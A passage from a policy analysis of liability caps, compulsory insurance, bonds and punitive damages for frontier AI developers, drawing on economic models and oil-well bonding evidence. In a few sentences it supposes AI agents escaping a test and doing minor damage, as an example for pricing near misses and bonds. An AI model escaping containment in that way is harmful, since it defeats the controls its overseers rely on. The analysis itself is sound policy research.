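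The length of OpenAI's pause suggests that damages were not the main reason for it. Rough figures from Gan's model of the race imply that a developer with $100 billion at stake would accept less than a day's delay to avoid the extra expected damages in the running example. OpenAI paused for two weeks, about fifteen times as long. But pausing one kind of training may not have delayed a release by two weeks, and OpenAI may have seen a much larger risk than the example assumes. If neither is true, its leaders were probably more worried about something else, such as regulation, their reputation or the harm itself.

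The pauses also followed incidents. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses depends on such warnings, and he concedes that liability would give developers too little incentive to prevent an uninsurable disaster that came without warning. If fear of damages delayed a model before any incident, that would be much better evidence for the critics of caps than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026.

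Liability also does not seem to have persuaded Anthropic to slow down unilaterally. thezvi interprets its share-offering documents to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic took that position when it faced no liability cap and had enough cash to pay a very large judgment.

### What lobbying can show

Companies spend money to influence liability rules, including in the dispute over Illinois SB 3444. When the European Union revised its product liability law, businesses objected mainly that stricter rules would harm innovation and competitiveness, according to Galasso and Luo. The new rules take effect in December 2026 and will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, Axios reports.

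Lobbying of this kind is good evidence that companies value protection, and it suggests that some people inside them think about damages. But it doesn't show that liability affects when they release models. In the running example, a $20 billion cap would save the developer $0.8 billion a year, which would justify a large lobbying budget even if the cap didn't change any of the developer's decisions. A company may also care more about everyday lawsuits than about catastrophes, and the people who lobby seldom decide whether a model is ready.

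No available data can show whether the prospect of catastrophic damages has ever changed the date of a frontier release. American developers all face much the same uncapped liability, so there is no capped group to compare them with. Even if a few states adopted a cap, developers would probably still release the same models nationwide, whereas a doctor works under the law of one state. Outsiders also rarely learn which releases a company postponed, and its lawyers' advice is usually confidential. If a court eventually orders OpenAI to hand over the documents it has to preserve, they may reveal what its executives discussed before the Hugging Face break-in.

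## Whether caps protect the largest developers

Critics also object that a cap would shield the largest developers from competition. A law entrenches existing firms when it gives them an advantage over newcomers that doesn't come from better products, lower costs or greater safety. Whether a cap does this depends on what each firm could lose without it, which firms qualify, and what they must do in return.

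### What a cap is worth to firms of different sizes

A cap saves a firm only damages it could otherwise have paid. If a firm can pay at most M dollars and has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe that costs more than M, a cap of C saves it p · (M − C) a year on average, as long as M is above C. In the running example, the cap is $20 billion and p is 1% without the safety program.

| Most the firm could pay | Expected yearly damages, no cap | Expected yearly damages, $20 billion cap | Yearly value of the cap |
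|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

The cap works like a subsidy that grows faster than a firm's ability to pay damages. For every $100 a firm could pay, the cap is worth 80 cents a year to the middle firm and 96 cents to the richest. The richest firm's actual gain is somewhat smaller, because without a cap it would buy the $1.5 billion safety program and halve its expected damages. The cap would therefore cut its yearly costs from $4 billion to $0.2 billion, a saving of $3.8 billion.

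Defenders of caps can use the same figures to argue that a cap makes competition fairer. Without a cap, the richest firm expects to pay 25 times as much as the poorest for an equally dangerous model, because bankruptcy limits what the poorest can lose. A $20 billion cap gives every firm the limit that the poorest already had.

This is right about yearly costs, which could matter a great deal if profits were thin. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a future in which competition holds AI companies' profit margins to about 1%. At that margin, $0.8 billion is the whole profit on $80 billion of sales. But after a catastrophe, the capped firm with $20 billion loses everything, while the one with $100 billion keeps $80 billion and can buy what is left of its rival. The cap also equalizes costs by taking money from victims, when lawmakers could instead require the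 poorer firm to buy insurance.

### Lenders, customers and mergers

A cap affects what firms pay to borrow, because in a bankruptcy, suppliers and lenders without collateral generally share what is left with the victims in proportion to their claims. Suppose one developer has $100 billion in assets and owes lenders $50 billion, while a smaller one has $20 billion and owes $10 billion. If either caused a $500 billion catastrophe and its liability were uncapped, the larger firm's lenders would lose 82% of their money and the smaller firm's lenders 96%. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe were 1%, the larger firm's lenders would need about 0.82 percentage points of extra interest to break even, and the smaller firm's about 0.96.

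Under a $20 billion cap, the larger firm could repay everyone, so its lenders would need no extra interest. The smaller firm's lenders would still lose a third of their money and need 0.33 points. The cap makes borrowing cheaper for both firms but more than doubles the gap between them. (Lower interest is one of the ways a firm receives the cap's value, so it doesn't add to the savings in the table.)

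Business customers have similar reasons to prefer the larger firm. A bank that builds its systems on a model wants the developer to survive an accident, and a developer's promise to cover a customer's legal bills is worth only what the developer can pay. If the cap protects the developer alone, victims will also sue the customer for damages above the cap, so customers will value such promises even more.

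A cap also removes an obstacle to mergers. Suppose two developers could each pay up to $50 billion in damages, and each has a model with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Without a cap, each expects to pay $0.5 billion a year, or $1 billion between them. If they merged and kept both models, an accident with either one could cost them the full $100 billion, so they would expect to pay about $2 billion a year. Under a $20 billion cap, they would expect to pay a total of $0.4 billion a year whether they merged or not. A rich developer that buys a risky start-up without a cap in place also exposes its own assets to the start-up's liabilities, unless it can keep those liabilities in a separate subsidiary.

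### Whether uncapped liability keeps newcomers out

The opposite concern is that heavy liability protects incumbents because only rich companies can bear it. In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, Lior (2021) rejects the claim that strict liability would concentrate the industry in a few well-financed companies. She argues that AI is already becoming monopolized, with no substantial connection to strict liability, and that insurance could help small companies enter the market.

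Her first reason shows that strict liability is not the main cause of concentration, though strict liability could still add to it. The accident model gives a better reason to doubt the claim, because in that model strict liability is cheap for a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes. A start-up with $100 million and a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe expects to pay $1 million a year, however far the harm exceeds its assets.

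Frequent lawsuits over ordinary harms are probably a bigger barrier. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, discusses claims that AI systems have libeled people. It points out that defending each claim is expensive even when the company wins, and that insurers may refuse to cover such claims. The richest companies may be able to insure themselves, but newer competitors might not. A $20 billion cap on catastrophic damages would not help these competitors, because claims for ordinary harms would be far below it.

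For the same reason, a cap does little to attract investment to small firms. Shareholders in a start-up worth $5 billion would lose everything in a catastrophe with or without a $20 billion cap. Only a cap below $5 billion would leave them anything, and it would excuse a firm with $100 billion from more than 95% of what it could pay.

### Insurance and certification as barriers

Compulsory insurance is harder on newcomers because it makes them pay for harm that bankruptcy would otherwise let them ignore. At a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, $20 billion of cover would cost at least $200 million a year. Goldstein and Salib report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. If insurers assigned such a model the same risk, the yearly premium would be about 40 times the cost of training it.

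An insurance requirement would shut out many small developers, but it would not necessarily entrench large ones. The premium reflects the harm a model might do, and a developer whose product isn't worth that risk should stay out. The requirement becomes unfair if insurers charge newcomers more than established firms for the same risk, for example because newcomers have no safety record. A large developer that can insure itself also avoids paying for an insurer's profit and overheads.

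Trout concedes that liability creates new barriers to entry, but he thinks an insurance mandate would keep them low. If insurance were optional, the safest developers might go without it, leaving insurers with the riskiest customers and forcing up premiums. A mandate would prevent this. He also thinks premiums would still be prohibitive without a cap on liability, but this is less convincing because an insurance policy has its own limit. A law could require $20 billion of cover and leave the developer liable for everything beyond it.

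Trout also expects insurers to pool their money to cover AI catastrophes, which would leave developers with little choice of insurer. In nuclear power, American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on liability cover for harm to the public. Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. But a mutual controlled by the leading developers would have a reason to overcharge newcomers or set tests that only large companies could afford. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to give newcomers a right to join on equal terms.

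Certification creates a similar problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. If certification cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. The smaller developer could decline certification, but it would then have to compete without its rival's protection.

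Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost as well as methods, which should make certification cheaper. Certifiers could also charge according to the number and danger of the models they examine. Some costs would remain fixed, though, because a careful test of a dangerous model takes about the same amount of work no matter who made it.

### Whether the industry would concentrate anyway

If only a few companies can survive in frontier AI under any liability rule, a cap's effect on entry matters less. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find that a few companies already control much of the supply chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, dominate the cloud computing that most developers have to rent. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little, which favors the company with the most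 customers.

Goldstein and Salib think this argument overlooks how quickly rivals catch up. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. A company content to be six months behind can therefore offer a nearly equal product for much less. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

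Both companies did so under ordinary tort law with no cap on catastrophic damages. This is good evidence that uncapped liability for negligence doesn't prevent entry, though strict liability might have a larger effect. Goldstein and Salib's claim that fixed costs are modest is weaker. They compare training costs of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. But few newcomers could match Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing, although much of that capacity will serve customers.

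The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe different firms. Entry at the frontier is becoming expensive, while companies slightly behind it can still compete cheaply. A cap near $20 billion would mostly subsidize companies at the frontier. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that subsidies to dominant companies can extend their lead in an industry that already tends to consolidate, but they note that governments can also direct support to smaller companies. A flat cap can't do that because it gives smaller companies nothing.

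### Who qualifies

The threshold for protection can matter more than the size of a cap. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444 would shield developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A developer below both thresholds would remain liable under ordinary law.

Smaller models are usually less dangerous, but a $100 million spending threshold could still deny the shield to developers whose models are as dangerous as those that qualify. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If one company qualifies by spending $150 million on a model, a follower might match it a year later for $15 million and not qualify. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen well short of the threshold.

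A threshold of this kind also encourages wasteful spending. Suppose a developer that could pay $5 billion in damages plans to spend $95 million on computing. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, the shield would be worth $50 million a year to the developer, so it would gain by spending another $6 million to qualify.

The legislation tracker BillTrack50 says SB 3444 would treat developers as meeting its safety requirements if they agreed to follow the European Union's rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Companies that already sell in Europe or work closely with the government would find this easier than newcomers would.

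OpenAI backed SB 3444, but Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable for some harms to children (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's choice is a reason to doubt that every large company thinks a liability shield is worth fighting for, even when the terms favor large companies. Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

Thresholds that impose duties can spare small firms the heaviest costs. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Annual audits would begin at thresholds of $50 million for revenue and $1 billion for AI spending over three years. At $5 billion for revenue and $10 billion for AI spending, levels that perhaps five companies reach, developers would also need continuing outside verification. A liability cap offered only to this top tier would instead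 favor the largest developers, because smaller firms would not have it.

A fixed threshold also covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. Ball warns that one aimed at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. If the threshold determined who qualified for a liability shield, more firms would qualify over time, so the advantage to large developers might shrink.

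### Developers of open models

Ball notes that developers that publish their models' weights often can't monitor how the models are used, and that a malicious user can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. If a cap required monitoring, most of these developers could not qualify. In the running example, an open-model developer able to pay $100 billion would then expect to pay $1 billion a year in damages, while an equally rich closed-model rival would expect to pay $0.2 billion.

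Excluding open models could weaken the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on, because many of the cheap followers they describe release their weights. But if monitoring prevents catastrophes, closed models are safer in that respect, and a law that rewards them does more than favor incumbents. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change.

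Some developers of open models are large. Meta has released several, so a monitoring rule could hurt one of the richest companies in the industry. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models do much to weaken the largest technology companies, because the models still run on those companies' clouds. Amazon, for instance, built a competing database service from the open-source database MongoDB.

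Lawmakers could accept other safeguards so that open models aren't excluded altogether. Ball's list includes government testing before release and checks on training data for security flaws. A developer can complete both before it publishes anything. They would have to be stricter for open models, because a developer can't recall published weights.

### Evidence from other industries

Most research on limited liability has measured accidents rather than market shares. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries, which suggests that liability can favor small firms when they can escape it through bankruptcy. Judson Boomhower found the reverse among oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made that escape harder by tightening its bond requirements. Small firms produced less, and harm fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with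 better environmental records, which increased concentration.

The 1994 liability shield for small aircraft manufacturers didn't keep newcomers out. It was worth most to companies with many old planes still in use, such as Cessna, which went back to making small planes after the law passed. But Cirrus, which had almost no old planes, began selling its first certified model a few years later and became one of the leading manufacturers. The shield helped Cirrus little at first, and a good new design mattered more to its success.

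The question also came up after the Deepwater Horizon spill, when some senators tried to raise the liability cap for offshore oil spills from $75 million to $10 billion. Opponents, including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, argued that only the largest oil companies could bear that much liability and that smaller drillers would have to leave the industry. The bill failed, so their prediction was never tested.

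### Which designs favor large developers

| Design | Whom it favors |
|---|---|
| Unlimited strict liability, no required insurance | Firms with few assets |
| Unlimited liability with compulsory insurance | Large firms, if newcomers pay more for the same risk |
| $20 billion cap for every developer | Firms that could pay more than $20 billion |
| Cap or shield only above a size threshold | Large firms, most strongly |
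| Cap that requires costly certification or monitoring | Large firms with closed models |
| Cap with a fee equal to what it saves each firm | Neither large firms nor newcomers |

Under the last design, a firm that could pay only $20 billion would owe no fee, and one that could pay $100 billion would owe $0.8 billion a year. If the richer firm adopted the safety program, its fee would fall to $0.4 billion. It would also save $0.1 billion in expected damages, so the program would be worth $0.5 billion a year to it, the same as with no cap. The fee therefore removes both the subsidy to large firms and the extra moral hazard. To set the fee, the government would have to estimate each developer's risk and ability to pay. Large developers would also have much less reason to ask for a cap.

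## Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance

The developer in the running example refuses the $1.5 billion safety program even without a cap, because it has too little at stake. Lawmakers could raise the amount at stake by making developers hold more capital, commit money before any accident, or buy insurance. They could impose any of these requirements without a cap, though defenders of caps often propose a cap in exchange for a duty to insure.

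### How the requirements work

A minimum capital rule bars a firm from an activity unless its assets exceed its debts by a set amount. The regulator checks the firm's accounts but not how carefully it works. The rule relies on the owners taking more care because they have more to lose, so it changes nothing for a firm that already has enough capital. It also fails if the assets lose their value before victims can claim them. Bank capital rules have had similar trouble with risks that the accounts don't show.

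A bond is money that a firm commits in advance to a particular obligation, such as sealing an old oil well. The firm can deposit cash or pay a fee to a surety company, which promises to pay the government if the firm doesn't meet the obligation. Because the surety's own money is at risk, it has reason to check whether the firm is solvent and keeps its promises. When bonds fail, it is usually because they are too small, so a firm can save money by forfeiting the bond and abandoning the obligation.

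A bond can also put victims ahead of other creditors. On the earlier figures, if Anthropic had $237 billion and its suppliers claimed $895 billion, victims owed $500 billion would get about $85 billion. If $20 billion of that $237 billion were already in a trust for victims, they would get about $96 billion. But Anthropic would lose everything in both cases, so the trust would not make it more careful.

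Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the firm's own. The insurer can charge a risky firm more, inspect it, or refuse to cover it until it takes precautions. This fails when the insurer can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, because the firm then pays the same premium whatever it does. It also fails if the insurer can't pay or is a captive, a company owned by the firm it insures.

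Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. The developer could pay about $0.2 billion a year for $20 billion of cover and still lose its whole $100 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe.

### Capital compared with insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares a pure capital requirement with the more common rule, which people can meet with assets, insurance or a mixture of the two. In one example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected loss is $1,000. Cover of $500,000 would cost them $5,000, which gives them a much stronger reason to ask whether the activity is worthwhile. If the insurer can see how careful they are, a precaution that lowers the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points cuts the premium by $500, whereas without insurance it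 would save them only $100.

A capital requirement doesn't improve care in this model, because people's assets are fixed and the requirement only determines who may take part. It keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also be the least careful. But it also excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it does, so the best capital requirement is always lower than the harm. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best capital requirement.

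If insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance may do worse than a minimum asset requirement alone. Insurance pays damages that the policyholder would otherwise have paid, and the premium leaves the policyholder with less to lose. In Shavell's example, the harm is 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 takes the precaution, because it saves 2.50 in expected damages, but stops taking it after paying even a small premium. The best rule is then to admit only people with assets of 50 and require no insurance. The precaution saves this person only 0.01 more than it costs, so the example proves that insurance can be worse but doesn't show that this is common.

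The premium barely reduces what a frontier developer has at stake, since paying $0.2 billion leaves $99.8 billion of its $100 billion. The effect of the cover depends on the size of the accident. After a $30 billion accident, a $20 billion policy would leave the developer only $10 billion to pay. Poorly priced insurance therefore reduces care most for moderate accidents. A large deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of any loss, would limit that reduction.

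Shavell adds that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can take the risk into account when they buy. He finds that the law should require insurance for the full harm when the victims are strangers, the firm can borrow against its profits, and insurers can observe how much care the firm takes. In the running example, that would mean $500 billion of cover, which no insurer sells.

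He also thinks that better incentives justify these rules more than compensation does, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. He cites a survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. Geistfeld (2026) makes a related objection to strict liability for AI in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, arguing that developers' insurers would often pay for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers, and customers would pay for both through higher prices.

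### When care makes a disaster smaller

Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that it makes the accident less harmful. A firm then takes full care, instead of none, only if the amount it has at stake is at least

h + x/p

where h is the harm that remains with full care, x is the cost of care and p is the chance of an accident. For the shutdown measure in the running example, this is $250 billion + $1.5 billion/0.01, the same $400 billion threshold as before.

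Below that threshold, extra capital does not make a firm more careful. A firm with $390 billion skips the shutdown measure, just as one with $10 billion does. Kim and Koh show that the best policy can therefore be to ban every firm below the threshold, including some that could pay for all the harm a careful firm would do. In the running example, running a model without the measure causes $5 billion a year of expected harm. Such a ban is best if even the richest careless firms gain less than that, on average, from running their models. In Shavell's model it is never best, because firms that can pay for nearly all the harm take nearly the right amount of care.

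Insurance can raise a firm above the threshold. If the developer with $100 billion had to buy $300 billion of cover, the shutdown measure would cut the developer's payment after a catastrophe by $100 billion and its insurer's by $50 billion. At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, these savings are worth $1.5 billion a year, just enough to pay for the measure if the insurer passes on its share through a lower premium. With less cover, the firm would still be discouraged from releasing models of little value, but it would not buy the measure.

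### The Texas bonding rule

The best evidence on these requirements comes from a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to post bonds. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), the price of a bond depended on the company's safety record and its ability to pay for damage.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction. From March 2002, each company had to post a bond when its yearly operating license came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, and companies with different months were similar in size, so Boomhower could compare companies just before and just after the rule applied to them.

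Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that about 10% of companies would normally have left the industry in a year, and that the rule added 5 to 6 percentage points. Among established producers, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the first year, up from 17% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left in each year. Many of the companies that left were tiny, since a fifth of all producers had revenues below about $27,000 a year.

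Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. License renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output, which suggests that the bond caused the cut. Producers also transferred more of their leases than usual in the last month or two before the deadline. Some high-cost production stopped instead of moving to larger companies, and Boomhower thinks the social cost of that production may have exceeded its benefit.

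Before the rule, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 unsealed wells for every lease they operated. After February 2003, when the rule applied to every company, the figure was about 0.025. The total number of abandoned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's summary, violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and didn't change noticeably among large ones.

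The evidence on exits is the strongest, because companies couldn't choose their renewal months. For abandoned wells, Boomhower compared the years before and after the change, so other events in those years may explain part of the fall. But the fall was sharp and came almost entirely from small companies, as the theory predicts. Some small companies became more careful, and those with the worst records tended to leave.

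A similar rule for AI would probably also drive out some of the smallest developers, but it is much less certain that it would prevent catastrophes. Every oil and gas well eventually needs sealing, which usually costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A surety can price that obligation from experience. In AI, a bond would suit a limited and fairly predictable cost, such as tracing and shutting down agents that escape from a test, better than it would suit a catastrophe.

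### How companies get around bonds

A bond loses its effect if the costs it covers rise and lawmakers don't adjust it. In New Mexico, the cost of sealing wells has more than quintupled, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Unreclaimed Oil and Gas Wells in New Mexico Hurt American Taxpayers* (2025). The group says that low bonds make it cheaper for companies to delay the work, pass wells to smaller operators or walk away. Raising the bonds is difficult too. *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) questioned whether proposed increases there were practical for surety and insurance companies, though Emerick was testifying for the oil industry.

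Texas also still has abandoned wells. *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, in the Texas Observer, describes a wave of them after 31 companies went bankrupt in the state in one year during the pandemic. Texas bases a company's bond on how many wells it has, which is a poor guide to what sealing them will cost.

Companies can also transfer the obligation. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. Transferred wells kept producing about as much as others but were less likely to be sealed. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

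An AI developer could avoid liability by selling an old or risky model to a company with few assets. To prevent this, a law could require the buyer to have as much cover as the seller, or keep the seller liable after the sale.

### What $20 billion of cover would add

Suppose the developer with $100 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers would provide for one company. After a $500 billion catastrophe, victims could collect $120 billion. If the premium fell in line with the risk, the $1.5 billion safety program would be worth $0.6 billion a year to the developer instead of $0.5 billion. The developer would need more than $200 billion of cover, ten times as much, for the program to be worth its cost.

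A $20 billion coverage requirement adds nothing to the money available for compensation if it only replaces the developer's own first $20 billion. That would happen if the developer bought the policy from a captive insurer it had funded itself. It would also happen if the law let the developer count its existing assets, as the common rule that Shavell describes does. A developer with $100 billion would then meet the requirement without buying any insurance. Even a genuine policy adds nothing in an accident that the developer could have paid for in full, because the insurer only pays part of what the developer would have paid.

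The same cover increases a poorer developer's incentive to invest in safety much more. A developer that could pay $5 billion would value the safety program at $25 million a year without insurance and $125 million with it. Even the higher figure is far below the program's price, but the premium of at least $200 million a year would also deter the firm from releasing a model that earned little.

Insurers currently sell far less cover than this. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of total cover. Cover of that size adds only $1.5 million a year to the value of the safety program.

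Ordinary insurers are also withdrawing. In 2026, more than 60 asked to exclude AI from their policies, and state insurance commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, so victims may find that a developer's customers are uninsured too. According to CSIS, insurers don't know how often losses will happen or how large they could be, and can't see how customers control the risk. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once, and insurers depend on claims not arriving together.

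Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated. They point out that many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and that cyber insurance also began with a few small products but is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about everyday claims, but growth in many small policies doesn't show that insurers would risk $20 billion on one developer.

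### When a cap with insurance is better than no cap

Insurers want a cap on what the policyholder owes, even though an insurance policy has its own limit. One reason is that in many American states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within the policy limit can end up owing the whole judgment. Larger claims also mean longer and more expensive lawsuits. And an insurer may cover the developer, its customers and some of the victims, so a single disaster could cost it money under hundreds of policies. The insurer can estimate its worst loss more easily if the law limits the total owed and makes only one company liable.

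Lawmakers could address much of this concern by guaranteeing that an insurer never owes more than the policy limit, while leaving the developer liable for the rest.

If insurers still refused, a cap with compulsory insurance could be better than uncapped liability, but only for firms that could pay less than the cap. If premiums track care, an insured firm behaves as if it had at stake the amount it could pay itself plus the required cover, up to the cap. Without a cap or insurance, it has only the amount it could pay itself at stake.

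| Arrangement | Yearly value of the program to a firm that could pay $5 billion | To a firm that could pay $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $25 million | $500 million |
| $20 billion cap, $20 billion of cover | $100 million | $100 million |
| $120 billion cap, $20 billion of cover | $125 million | $600 million |
| No cap, $20 billion of cover | $125 million | $600 million |
| $20 billion cap, $20 billion of cover, premium ignores care | nothing | nothing |

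A $20 billion cap with full insurance makes the poorer firm willing to pay four times as much for safety, and the richer firm only a fifth as much. Most leading developers could probably pay far more than $20 billion, so this combination would make them less careful. A cap of $120 billion or more would avoid this, if it were still low enough to persuade insurers to take part.

The last arrangement in the table is the most dangerous. If the policy covers everything the firm can owe and the premium doesn't depend on care, damages give the firm no reason to be careful. Without a cap, the richer firm would still stand to lose nearly $100 billion of its own in a catastrophe, however badly the insurer set the premium.

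### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Judgment-proofness is the standard reason for requiring insurance, which Kyle Logue examined at length in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (1993). Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurers can also correct other problems, such as founders' overconfidence. Insurers can audit a company's safety practices, refuse claims when it breaks the terms of its policy, and pay for safety research that all their customers need. But being insured also makes companies less careful, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh that effect.

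He therefore proposes requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. The requirement would ban pure captives and encourage developers to form one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual. He thinks a broad requirement that included everyday losses would achieve less, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already push companies to prevent those.

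*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) defends compulsory insurance as an alternative to certification by auditors. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, but an insurer that is too lenient loses money when claims arrive. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

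Weil expects insurers to write one-year policies and reassess a developer when it starts a major training run or publishes a model's weights. They would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open about their systems. He notes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss data for either.

The cyber insurance market is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use it to argue for caution in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and insurers never developed good ways to verify what customers were doing. Their questionnaires became a standard security checklist, but a company can complete one without becoming much safer. Trout cites earlier work by Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham on insurers that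 charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information that might be used in court.

Weil's answer to underpricing, that the insurer bears the loss, works when claims are frequent. But if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, an insurer that charged half the proper premium would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It would take customers from more careful insurers for most of that time, and its managers might have left before anyone discovered the mistake.

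Trout's proposal deals with this better than Weil's, because a single mutual wouldn't need to win customers from rivals. It could also examine a handful of developers much more closely than cyber insurers can examine thousands of businesses. But its owners would be the developers it was supposed to discipline, and they might all prefer low premiums.

Weil accepts that insurers won't price the most extreme risks, because those losses would bankrupt them too. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He adds that most precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, also reduce extreme risks. This is plausible for measures that make accidents rarer, but less so for the shutdown measure in the running example, since an insurer with a $20 billion limit pays the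 same after a $250 billion disaster as after a $500 billion one.

Other proposals would make the whole industry share the cost of losses too large for insurers to pay, or have the government cover those losses and charge developers for the coverage.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. If a developer's conduct causes a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends such damages alongside compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

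Let U be the part of a catastrophe's harm that nobody could collect, q the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and n the yearly chance of a near miss. To make the developer pay for the uncollectable risk on average, the award for each near miss should be

q · U/n

In the running example, U is $400 billion and q is 1%. If the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, the award should be $40 billion, which the developer could pay. Its expected punitive damages would then be $4 billion a year. If the safety program also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the developer $2 billion a year in punitive damages and $0.5 billion in ordinary ones. The total of $2.5 billion a year is the program's full value to society, so the developer would buy it.

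This depends on near misses being fairly common. If they were less than four times as frequent as catastrophes, the award would have to exceed $100 billion, and the developer couldn't pay it. The court would also have to adjust the award for precautions that limit a disaster's size. With the shutdown measure, for instance, the right award would be $15 billion.

In 2024 Trout raised four objections to basing punitive damages on the uninsurable risks that small accidents indicate. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that are good indicators of these risks may be hard to find. Judges and juries would estimate the risks inconsistently. And the awards would be such an unclear guide to what needs fixing that developers might spend money on better lawyers instead of safety.

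The constitutional objection is serious because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid. If a near miss did $50 million of harm, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $500 million, a small fraction of the $40 billion in the example.

Estimating the risk is an equally serious problem. Suppose AI agents broke out of a test and did minor damage. If one expert thought there had been a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe with $400 billion of uncollectable harm, the award would be $4 billion. If another expert put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it would be $40 million. Trout prefers his proposed government fee on each large training run, based on a survey of experts. The survey would also rely on guesses, but it would combine many of them, whereas each award would depend on one court's estimate.

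Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the law would need to require incident reports and punish concealment.

A liability cap could defeat Weil's proposal unless it exempted punitive damages. A cap of $20 billion per event would halve the $40 billion award. The safety program would then save the developer $1.1 billion a year, with $1 billion of that in punitive damages and $0.1 billion in ordinary damages, so the developer would again refuse to pay $1.5 billion for the program.

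## Caps that depend on mandatory safeguards

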